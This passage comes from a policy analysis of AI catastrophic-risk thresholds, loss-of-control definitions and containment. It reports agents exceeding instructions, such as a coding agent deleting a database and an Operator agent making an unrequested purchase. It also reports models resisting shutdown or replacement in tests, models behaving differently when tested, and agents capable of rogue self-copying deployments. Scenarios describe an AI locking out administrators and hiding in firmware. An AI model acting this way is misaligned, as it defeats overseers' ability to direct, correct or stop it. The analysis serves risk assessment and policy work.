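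The act requires both the harm and the conduct. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists expert-level assistance separately, after the casualties and damage, as though either the harm or the conduct would be enough. It also gives the casualty threshold as "50 or more", but the act requires more than 50. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) keeps the two conditions together, as the act does.

The difference matters in realistic cases. Suppose an AI system that helps direct air traffic makes an error that causes two aircraft to collide, killing 300 people. That is six times the harm the act requires. But the system did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and its honest mistake would not be murder or assault if a human had made it. Under the act's wording, the risk of such a collision is therefore not a catastrophic risk. The separate Illinois bill on liability would probably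 include it if the system had acted without human intervention, because that bill covers conduct that would be a crime of negligence.

Or suppose a criminal gang closely supervises a model at every step of a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property. The act's second kind of conduct must occur without meaningful human oversight. It's debatable whether a gang's supervision should count, but on a literal reading it does, so the attack falls outside the definition. The same attack would qualify if the model had carried it out on its own.

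The act excludes three kinds of risk, whatever their size. The first is risk from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so a military AI system in lawful federal use could threaten any number of lives without creating a "catastrophic risk" under California law. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

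### What the single-incident rule leaves out

The committee evidently meant the single-incident requirement to cover both casualties and property damage, since its analysis lists the two separately and then requires "such harm" to arise from a single incident. The rule's own wording is less clear, because "arising from a single incident" comes after the property damage and a reader could take it to apply only to property.

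The rule leaves out harm that accumulates across separate incidents. A disaster with 51 victims would reach the threshold, but if a model separately helped ten poisoners who each killed 40 people with a chemical weapon, no single incident would reach it, even though 400 people would be dead.

It can also be hard to say where one incident ends and the next begins. If a model, acting without supervision, tricked two million people into sending it $1,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion. A prosecutor might call this one scheme, while the developer might call it two million small thefts. The act's definitions do not include "incident", so a court would have to choose.

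The rule matters most for slow changes. The committee describes a class of "systemic risks" that includes disruption of the labour market and dependence on a few AI models, but the definition excludes these unless they lead to a qualifying incident. It also excludes the scenario in which people gradually hand over all important decisions to AI systems, since nobody attacks anyone and no system evades control when people keep choosing to delegate. Under the act, this would not be a catastrophic risk at any stage, even if humans permanently lost all say over the future.

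The threshold of 50 people sets the size of disaster that developers must plan for, but the act also requires them to report some much smaller events. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It can also include a case where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring but hurts no one, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

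### The European Union's criteria

The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI models without setting a minimum number of deaths. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

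The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The Assembly committee explains that regulators can also consider other evidence, such as the results of capability tests or whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. These criteria identify which models need attention but don't define how much harm would be too much.

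The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. It names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To identify other risks, developers consider features such as how quickly the harm could arise, whether it could set off further harms, and whether it would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

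The Code is better suited than SB 53 to harm that builds up slowly, because it has no single-incident rule. It also includes manipulation, which is not among SB 53's three kinds of conduct. Unlike any of the thresholds in the table, the Code considers whether harm can be reversed. But "difficult or impossible to reverse" is only one of several features it lists, and it also describes much smaller harms, such as a leak of medical records.

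The Code's drawback is that two developers can disagree about whether the same risk is acceptable, because each sets its own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. SB 53 also lets developers choose their own capability thresholds, but they all use the same figure for the harm those capabilities might cause.

### Why legislators choose low thresholds

In its analysis, the committee explains why SB 53 names those three kinds of conduct. It follows the advice of experts commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, who told legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The committee believes a frontier model can do things that used to require an expert, such as guiding somebody through making a pathogen.

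The analysis gives no reason for setting the casualty threshold at 50. Legislators lowered it from 100 while weakening much of the rest of the bill, for example by removing a requirement for independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis lists these concessions but does not mention that the threshold fell.

The best argument for a low threshold is that nobody can tell in advance how large a disaster will be. A model that gives expert help with a pathogen might contribute to 60 deaths or to 60 million, depending on the pathogen and the response. A developer who had to plan only for disasters that kill at least 10 million people could argue that any given weapon would probably kill fewer. A threshold of "more than 50" has no upper limit, so it includes the worst cases without requiring anyone to prove they are likely. Even sudden human extinction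 would qualify if it resulted from a single incident involving one of the three kinds of conduct.

A second argument is that SB 53's duties are light, since it mainly requires companies to publish and report. The Assembly committee describes it as much narrower than SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, although he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. It's reasonable to require a safety plan for a disaster that might kill 51 people, but harder to justify halting all AI development over such a disaster.

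Smaller incidents also provide evidence. Regulators can learn from a failure that injures a few people and change the rules, but they may not have that chance after a failure that kills a tenth of humanity. The committee cites the *International AI Safety Report*'s point that rules based on little evidence may prove useless, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared.

### What critics object to

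The business groups whose letter the committee reprints object mainly to who has to comply and how. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argue that the $500 million revenue test leaves out small developers with dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also consider $1 million too high a penalty for what might be a paperwork error. Their point about small developers is fair, and it also concerns severity, since a pathogen is just as deadly if the company behind the model is small. The legislature concedes in the act that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

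Other critics think the law is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has partly addressed this objection by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

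The threshold has two further weaknesses. The first is that inflation will reduce its real value, and California's annual review is not designed to correct this. The act instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk".

The second is more serious for anyone trying to separate catastrophic from existential risk. A company can report that it has assessed a model's "catastrophic risk" without saying whether it meant 60 deaths or the end of humanity. These call for different levels of caution, since a society might accept a one in a thousand chance of 60 deaths in return for large benefits but refuse the same chance of human extinction. SB 53 allows developers to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their safety plans but does not require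 them to. Developers should use such thresholds to report separately on harms that would exceed a global threshold, such as 10 million deaths, and on losses that might be permanent.

### Why no death toll marks the existential line

Legislators could not mark an existential catastrophe by adding tiers with higher death tolls, unless the highest tier required everyone to die.

If the threshold were the death of 90 per cent of humanity, about 820 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. The people of that time went on to build modern industry. Survivors of a disaster would face different conditions, some better and some worse, but no one could conclude from their number alone that humanity's future was lost. A threshold of 99 per cent would still leave 82 million survivors and the same uncertainty.

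Lowering the death-toll threshold doesn't capture a world where people are comfortable but powerless, because that outcome involves no deaths. Measured in money, such a world might even look like an improvement, because an economy run by capable AI systems could grow quickly while people lost all say over it.

The extinction-only definition in the U.S. Code avoids the difficulty because it requires everyone to die. Under the broader definitions, a death toll is only evidence about whether survivors could recover, though it can be strong evidence. An analyst might reasonably examine any scenario that kills more than half of humanity for signs of permanent loss. But 400 million deaths spread evenly across the world would leave every country with most of its engineers, doctors and farmers, while the same number concentrated among the people who run power grids and make fertiliser could do far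 more lasting damage.

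## Judging whether humans have lost control

The third judgement is whether people can still reliably direct, correct or shut down the AI system. Most official definitions of loss of control start from a similar question, but they differ on whether the loss must last and whether it must cause harm. The same incident can therefore count as a loss of control under European guidance but not under the definition that scientists agreed in Singapore.

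### What the definitions require

The EU's Code of Practice has one of the broadest definitions of loss of control. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Losing any one of these three abilities for any length of time is enough.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, adds a condition. Its 2025 edition defines loss of control as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition seems to define it differently. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the newer definition as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. If a company could regain control only by replacing every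 server it owns, its situation would count under that summary. It might not count under the 2025 wording, because replacing the servers is arguably a clear path, even if an expensive one.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, keeps the requirement that there be no clear path to regaining control. The 2025 version referred to "advanced AI systems such as AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can), but the new version drops that example. It also says that people can lose control either by passively ceding it or because a system actively undermines it.

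RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". Because this definition includes harm, a system that escaped its developer and then did nothing dangerous would probably not qualify.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, defines loss of control as any of seven kinds of behaviour. The first is behaving contrary to instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when its user asked for 500. The last covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". A judge might infer from "otherwise" that the first six kinds count only if they are also harmful to humanity,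 which would make the definition very narrow.

Who has lost control also matters. If thieves steal a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't shut it down but the thieves can. Under the International AI Safety Report's wording, the theft is not a loss of control, because the model is not outside "anyone's control". Under the EU Code's wording, the answer depends on which humans the Code refers to.

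Writers also differ over how capable the system has to be. Some of the writers Stix and colleagues reviewed refer to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Older industries don't supply a standard definition. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flightpath. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing piece of radioactive material.

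### A deleted database

Stix and colleagues discuss a real incident in which a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, wiped a production database, the live data that a service depends on. Its user had explicitly told it not to make any changes. Stix and colleagues compare whether humans lost control under the definitions in the EU Code and the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the table adds the other definitions.

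| Definition | Is the deletion a loss of control? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Yes, read literally | The agent acted against its instructions |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes, read literally | The user could not reliably direct the agent |
| RAND (2025) | Doubtful | Oversight failed, but one lost database is a long way from a catastrophe |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | No | The user could easily regain control |
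| International AI Safety Report (2026), as ASIS International summarises it | No | Regaining control was neither expensive nor impossible |
| Singapore Consensus (2026) | No | There was a clear path to regaining control |

The three verdicts would still be "no" even if nobody ever recovered the data, because they concern control of the agent, and humans can regain that control without repairing the damage.

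Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the EU Code meant to include such small incidents. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and one deleted database is far too small and local to be one. The ninth recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supports their view. Under that recital, developers should, in cases of doubt, interpret the Code's list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

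They also argue that none of the published loss-of-control scenarios whose cost they could estimate was so minor. This is weaker evidence, because they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that have little reason to describe an accident in which one company loses its data.

The three abilities in the EU definition are the best starting point for classifying a scenario, because an operator can check each of them now. It is better to judge separately whether there is a clear path to regaining control, because that is a forecast, and two competent people can make different forecasts from the same facts. Analysts can then describe the database incident as a brief failure to direct one agent, with control quickly regained, without arguing about whether to call it "loss of control".

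### Evidence that control is slipping

Checking the three abilities is hard. An operator who has never tried to shut a system down doesn't know whether the attempt would work. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be difficult to identify when it happened. People could be on course for a serious loss before any damage appears.

Casper and Mindermann look for evidence of whether a system has the capabilities it would need to undermine human control, such as evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money or computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. They also look for evidence of how often it uses these capabilities, and why. A system's capabilities may not match how often it tries to use them. For example, a system that often tries to avoid shutdown but is bad at it remains under control as long as it doesn't improve.

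In some test scenarios, AI systems have used their limited abilities to avoid being replaced. Other tests have measured whether systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown. Casper and Mindermann regard these results as evidence about particular components of a loss of control, but they think current capabilities are still insufficient for a full one.

A reassuring test result is also less informative than it used to be, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. When Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo concluded the evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

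According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concludes that AI systems cannot yet create loss-of-control scenarios and that there is too little evidence to determine when or how they might. That conclusion predates the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 and depends on a demanding definition of loss of control. Under a literal reading of the EU wording, people already lose control of AI systems regularly, in small ways and for short periods.

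People can also give up control deliberately. Casper and Mindermann cite projects such as Conway and Moltbook as signs that existing agents can pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy, with some earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. If someone releases such an agent and it later becomes impossible to stop, a search of its history for deception or sabotage might find nothing, because it did not have to escape.

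### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the definitions by reviewing what researchers describe in 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They counted a passage as a scenario if it explained in detail how an outcome came about or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so they kept any scenario that met at least one of four definitions: the EU's, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, and those in the 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

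They rated these 12 on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes while it is falling, rather than standing the fallen ones up again. They use economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, because worse and longer disasters tend to cost more.

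They then divided the range into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss at $1.4 billion. The figure comes from a 2011 risk assessment led by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it caused $1 billion in losses, and they adjusted it for inflation. The assessment's threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million, so they chose the highest threshold available. The line between bounded and strict loss is existential catastrophe, for which they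 found no dollar figure in the literature.

To plot the scenarios, they converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the damage in dollars, divided by about 14.74 and multiplied by 100, so $1 of damage scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The national threshold of $1.4 billion scores 62, and $1 trillion scores about 81. Every tenfold increase in damage adds 6.8 points, so the scale is very compressed at the top. A score of 50 represents only about $23 million.

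The table lists the 12 scenarios with scores calculated from the estimated costs.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email assistant makes people in the United States more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause blackouts across the United States and Europe | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
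| AI-directed weapons set off fighting in Southeast Asia | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| An AI security system paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons worldwide with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down a network of automated companies, which causes decades of economic hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| A superintelligent system releases a deadly virus | $120 trillion | 96 |
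| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | 100 |

The first eight are bounded losses of control, and the four extinctions are strict ones. None is a deviation, which Stix and colleagues illustrate with real incidents such as the deleted database. They also cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

### A bounded loss in detail

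The AI security system in the table comes from "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario that Kalra and Boudreaux wrote for RAND in 2025. Organisations rapidly adopt the system because it greatly reduces security incidents, and by 2027 it operates across many sectors. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security. It treats human delays as a risk, locks administrators out and responds to shutdown attempts as if they were attacks. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI is hard to remove because it has embedded itself in backups and in firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Recovery is slow, and the United States has to ask for foreign aid.

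Stix and colleagues count a case in which people eventually regain control as a loss of control under both the EU definition and the 2025 International AI Safety Report, because for a time there is no clear path to regaining it. "No clear path" must therefore describe the prospects at the time, as "permanent" does in the expected-value definition of existential catastrophe.

The cost estimate of $13.3 trillion is the average of two figures for an imagined hurricane striking the whole of the United States at once. If it did as much damage everywhere as Hurricane Sandy did in New York and New Jersey, the cost would be $1.28 trillion. If it cost the country the same share of a year's economic output as Hurricane Maria cost Puerto Rico, 87 per cent, the total would be $25.4 trillion. The higher figure is about twenty times the lower one, but they score 91 and 82, so this uncertainty looks small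 on the graph.

The average exceeds Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of $10 trillion for a global catastrophe, while the lower estimate falls well short of it. Since nearly all of the direct damage is in one country, it is debatable whether the event is a global catastrophe. It is clearly not an existential catastrophe, because the country recovers and the rest of the world can help.

### Problems with the scale

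Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect proxy and that their boundaries are not exact. The main problem is that they use the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on one diagonal line and the graph contains no more information than a list of those estimates. They defend this by saying that severity and persistence are roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted, but the two would differ in other cases.

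A trading system that wiped out $2 trillion of wealth in an hour would score 83 for persistence, even if its operators then switched it off easily. If a self-copying program did $1 million of damage a year and nobody managed to remove it for fifty years, the $50 million total would score 52. That would make the program a deviation, the category for events that are easy to contain.

A separate measure of persistence would still not show whether the loss was permanent. Persistence is defined here as how hard the harm is to stop, while a strict loss is one from which society can never recover. Two disasters might be equally hard to stop, but the survivors of one might rebuild in ten years while the survivors of the other never do.

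The scale also measures damage, which is a poor guide to how much control people have lost. In the email scenario, a popular writing assistant gradually makes people distrustful and easily offended. Stix and colleagues estimate the damage by assuming that one per cent of American adults develop an anxiety disorder as a result and adding up the medical bills. Nothing in the scenario suggests that the assistant's makers couldn't change or withdraw it once they noticed. By contrast, a system that had secretly copied itself to thousands of computers but done nothing else yet would score close to 0.

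The scale is least informative near the top. Its 100 mark, which represents extinction, is $550 trillion, roughly the average of the world's total wealth ($487 trillion) and a $600 trillion estimate from Richard Posner's 2004 work, which values a human life at $50,000. The $550 trillion comes to about $67,000 for each person alive. Someone who valued a life at $10 million would reach the 100 mark with 55 million deaths, less than 1% of the world's population.

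Neither estimate includes anyone who might have lived later, so the scale omits most of what makes extinction worse than other disasters. The deadly virus in the table kills between a quarter and just over a third of humanity and scores 96, only four points below extinction. Bostrom thinks the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. If each of those were also worth $50,000, extinction would cost $5 × 10<sup>20</sup> and score 140.

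The taxonomy leaves out disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain to include. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from Dung's and Carlsmith's works on permanent disempowerment, which discuss extinction as one form it could take. Stix and colleagues assign both the dollar cost of extinction, so no point on the graph represents people who survive without power. Yet they describe the boundary of strict loss as the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". A comfortable but powerless world fits that description, although it might cost nothing in dollars.

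The terms "deviation" and "bounded loss" still help distinguish a deleted database from a national emergency. The scores are best used only to compare the harm done by disasters that people recover from.

### Cause and outcome

The taxonomy is flawed at its top level because strict loss of control combines a cause (loss of control) with an outcome (existential catastrophe), and either can occur without the other.

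| | Humanity keeps its long-term potential | Humanity permanently loses most of its potential |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control of the AI system | A group uses AI to design a pathogen that kills 400 million people, and the survivors rebuild | A small group uses obedient AI systems to rule the world permanently |
| People lose control of the AI system | An AI security system paralyses the United States, which slowly recovers | An AI system releases biological weapons and kills everyone |

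The officials of the world regime in the top right cell might be able to direct, modify and shut down its AI systems whenever they like. No loss of control would then have occurred under the EU definition, even though nearly everyone would have lost control of their future. A government that checked only whether AI systems follow instructions would miss this danger.

The bottom left cell covers a wide range. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that concerns about loss of control extend from present-day risks to existential ones. The concerns they describe also involve very different routes, from a system that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to gradual disempowerment. An analyst who knows only that people have lost control can therefore say little about severity without also knowing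 what the system can reach and whether anyone can stop it.

Analysts should record control and outcome separately, with a date for each. For "CyberChain Reaction", they would record under control that in 2028 administrators lost the ability to direct and shut down the security system, and that they slowly regained it. Under outcome, they would record that the United States suffered between about $1 trillion and $25 trillion in damage and recovered with foreign help.

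## Judging whether the system can still be stopped

People who have lost control of an AI system may still be able to stop it. A system is uncontrollable if people cannot direct it, and uncontainable if they cannot limit or end its effects. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet. It was uncontrollable almost from the start, because it copied itself far more often than he had intended and he could not call it back. But it was containable, and administrators cleared it from most of their machines within days.

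In the imagined pandemic that kills 400 million people, by contrast, the group that designed the pathogen can switch off its AI system at any moment, but the virus would keep spreading. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. They point out that the usual argument for an off switch holds only if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines they can reach, and can shut those machines down without creating a greater hazard.

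Defenders can try to confine a system where it runs or protect the targets it might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the EA Forum, contrasts the older question of whether people could keep a superintelligent system confined with the newer idea of protecting infrastructure so well that the system's attacks fail. Protecting infrastructure would also work against an obedient system used by a criminal or a hostile state, whereas confinement by the developer would not. According to the post, such protection would be difficult to achieve.

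### Seven conditions

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss five properties that help a system act independently: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. They also discuss late detection and society's dependence on the system, which concern the people around it. The paper is conceptual and contains no data. The table lists what an analyst could look for under each condition.

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | What would help restore control |
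|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system completes the relevant tasks in tests that use its real tools and permissions | Removing the tools that turn the ability into action, and strengthening defences at the target |
| Autonomy | Logs show long series of actions that nobody reviewed | Requiring approval before any action that people cannot undo |
| Access to tools and resources | The system holds passwords, money or computing power, or people act on its advice without checking it | Revoking the passwords, freezing the money and cutting the connections |
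| Ability to persist | Activity continues after operators end it, or they cannot account for every copy | Deleting every copy and rebuilding from clean backups |
| Strategic competence | The system changes its behaviour in response to what defenders do | Using several independent measures, including some that work however the system responds |
| Late detection | In past incidents and drills, operators learned of the problem long after it began | Automatic limits that act on warning signs before anyone understands the cause |
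| Dependence | The organisation has not recently managed without the system | A working alternative, staff who can run it, and practice shutdowns |

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that their five properties are not a checklist. A single action can do lasting damage even if the system never persists, and a system with little autonomy can still help a person who intends harm. The properties also can't be added up into a score. A very capable model on an isolated computer may be easier to stop than a mediocre one that runs a country's payment system.

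Access is often the easiest condition to change. If the coding agent that deleted its user's database had been given read-only access, the same mistake wouldn't have harmed the database. Capability is much harder to take away, especially once the system runs on computers its developer doesn't own. Written permissions are only partial evidence of access, because a system may be able to do things nobody authorised, or may influence someone who has the authority it lacks.

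A system can be more autonomous than it looks on paper. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome. Suppose a reviewer approved 5,000 actions last month, spent four seconds on each and refused none. The organisation could truthfully say that a person had approved every action, but the system was acting alone in practice.

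Evidence of strategic competence should come from how a system behaves when someone opposes it. Mathematicians have shown that in some models of decision-making, the best strategies tend to preserve options or gain power. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this result does not show that trained AI systems will adopt such strategies.

Late detection can defeat safeguards that would otherwise work. OpenAI said it took about a week in July 2026 to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Knowing that an attack is under way may not be enough either. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their key needs in shaping the international response was to establish who was behind the attack.

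Dependence differs from the other conditions because people may still have the technical means to stop the system but choose not to. Barrett and colleagues write that a shutdown may cost a company revenue, interrupt a public service or meet resistance from powerful investors. Managers who have staked their reputations on the system may also be slow to admit that it has a problem. An official's legal right to order a shutdown is therefore weak evidence of containment if a shutdown would leave hospitals without records and nobody has rehearsed working on paper.

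### How a shutdown can fail

Barrett and colleagues study these problems with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in safety-critical industries. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works as designed. In the simplest case, people send commands to a process that contains an AI system and use sensors to monitor what the process is doing. They choose commands based on their own understanding of how the process works.

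Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control loop, look for commands that would be unsafe, and trace the causes. STPA recognises four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which for an emergency shutdown would be as follows:

- Nobody orders the shutdown when it is needed.
- Somebody orders it when it is not needed, and an essential service stops for no reason.
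- The order comes at the wrong time, for example after the system has already copied itself elsewhere.
- The shutdown lasts for the wrong length of time, for example because operators restart the service before they have removed every copy.

Operators may fail to order a shutdown because they depend on the system or because they misunderstand it. They may believe that testing has confirmed its goals when a system with similar but harmful goals would have passed the same tests. They may also underestimate what it can do and use safeguards designed for a weaker system. Overestimating it is dangerous too, because they may rely on it for work it can't do.

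Orders can come too late if the system acts faster than people can respond. Operators then have to predict what it will do, which is hard if the system is complex. Barrett and colleagues also warn that organisations may relax safeguards after a quiet period because they mistake luck for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

STPA also reveals a case where a simple test of obedience would give the wrong result. A system may refuse a command because obeying would breach a safety limit that its designers set. Operators have then lost some control, but the refusal may prevent an accident.

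The method builds on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that safeguards often decay long before anything goes wrong. Staff become complacent, or their understanding of the process falls out of date when it changes. These weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several at once. Audits can find them earlier, so a judgement that a system is containable should include the date of the last audit or drill.

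Barrett and colleagues tried their framework on an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. They found it straightforward to apply, but the exercise does not show that it would have prevented a real accident. Their detailed analysis covers only human controllers supervising one process in everyday operation. It omits systems that change their own design and interactions among several AI agents, both of which feature in many of the worst scenarios. They also say that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every hazard. STPA is therefore good for finding reasons a shutdown might fail, but not for proving that it will work.

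### Growth against removal

Containment becomes a race if a system can copy itself. Suppose that the number of copies grows by a fraction *g* each week and that defenders then remove a fraction *r* of them. Starting from *N*<sub>0</sub> copies, the number after *t* weeks is

$$N_t = N_0\,[(1+g)(1-r)]^t$$

If the number of copies grows by 20 per cent each week and 30 per cent are then removed, each week's total is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times the previous week's. The table shows what happens to 1,000 copies at different rates.

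| Weekly growth | Weekly removal | Weekly multiplier | Result for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.84 | Fewer than one after about 40 weeks |
| 20% | 16.7% | 1.00 | No change |
| 20% | 10% | 1.08 | Number doubles in about nine weeks |
| 100% | 30% | 1.40 | Number doubles in about two weeks |
| 5% | 10% | 0.945 | Fewer than one after about 122 weeks |

Defenders keep the number of copies steady when *r* = *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the weekly growth rate and *r* is the share of copies they remove each week. At 20 per cent growth, they must remove one copy in six each week. If the copies double every week, defenders must remove half. Removing 10 per cent a week is enough to contain a slow-growing system but not a faster one. No single capability therefore marks the point at which a system becomes uncontainable, and an analyst has to estimate both rates.

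Clearing time grows much more slowly than the starting number of copies. At the rates in the first row, a million copies would take about 79 weeks to clear, twice as long as a thousand. Late detection adds time by raising the starting number. If nobody notices the system for ten weeks, the original 1,000 copies become about 6,200, and clearing them takes 50 weeks instead of 40.

The seven conditions affect the two rates. Capability and access to money or computers tend to raise the growth rate. A system that persists, adapts or goes unnoticed is harder to remove, and a society that depends on it may not try hard enough to remove it.

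Real rates would not stay constant. Defenders would probably find the easiest copies first, and the rest would be harder to remove. If removal fell from 30 per cent to 15 per cent once 100 copies were left, defenders would still reach that point after about 13 weeks, but the multiplier would then become 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 and the number of copies would start to rise again. Growth could also slow as the system runs out of computers it can use, which would help the defenders.

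A result below one copy is only an average, so one forgotten copy could still restart the process. The number of copies also doesn't measure harm, since a single copy that controls a power grid could do more damage than 10,000 idle ones.

### Evidence that systems can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the success rate in its self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests took place in controlled environments, where no defenders were trying to find and remove the copies.

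The test results show that the skills are improving quickly, but they are weak evidence of whether copies would multiply outside the laboratory. If making a copy took five separate steps and a system had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. But if it could try ten times without anyone noticing, its chance of making at least one copy would be better than even.

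More recent evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside the companies that built them had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information that the companies do not publish.

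METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. This was a judgment about what could happen, not a report that it had. Agents of this kind might escape direction for a while, but the company could probably remove them once it looked, so on this evidence they were potentially uncontrollable but still containable.

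METR's finding describes agents from early 2026. It is weak reassurance about newer ones, because METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust as capabilities improved. The finding also concerns companies monitoring their own systems, whereas a stolen or openly published model could run on computers whose owners lack the staff and tools to search for it.

### Measures of last resort

If ordinary removal fails, governments could turn to more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system. Vermeer assumed that the rogue AI was spreading globally and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose measures that could have worldwide reach and that the United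 States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice.

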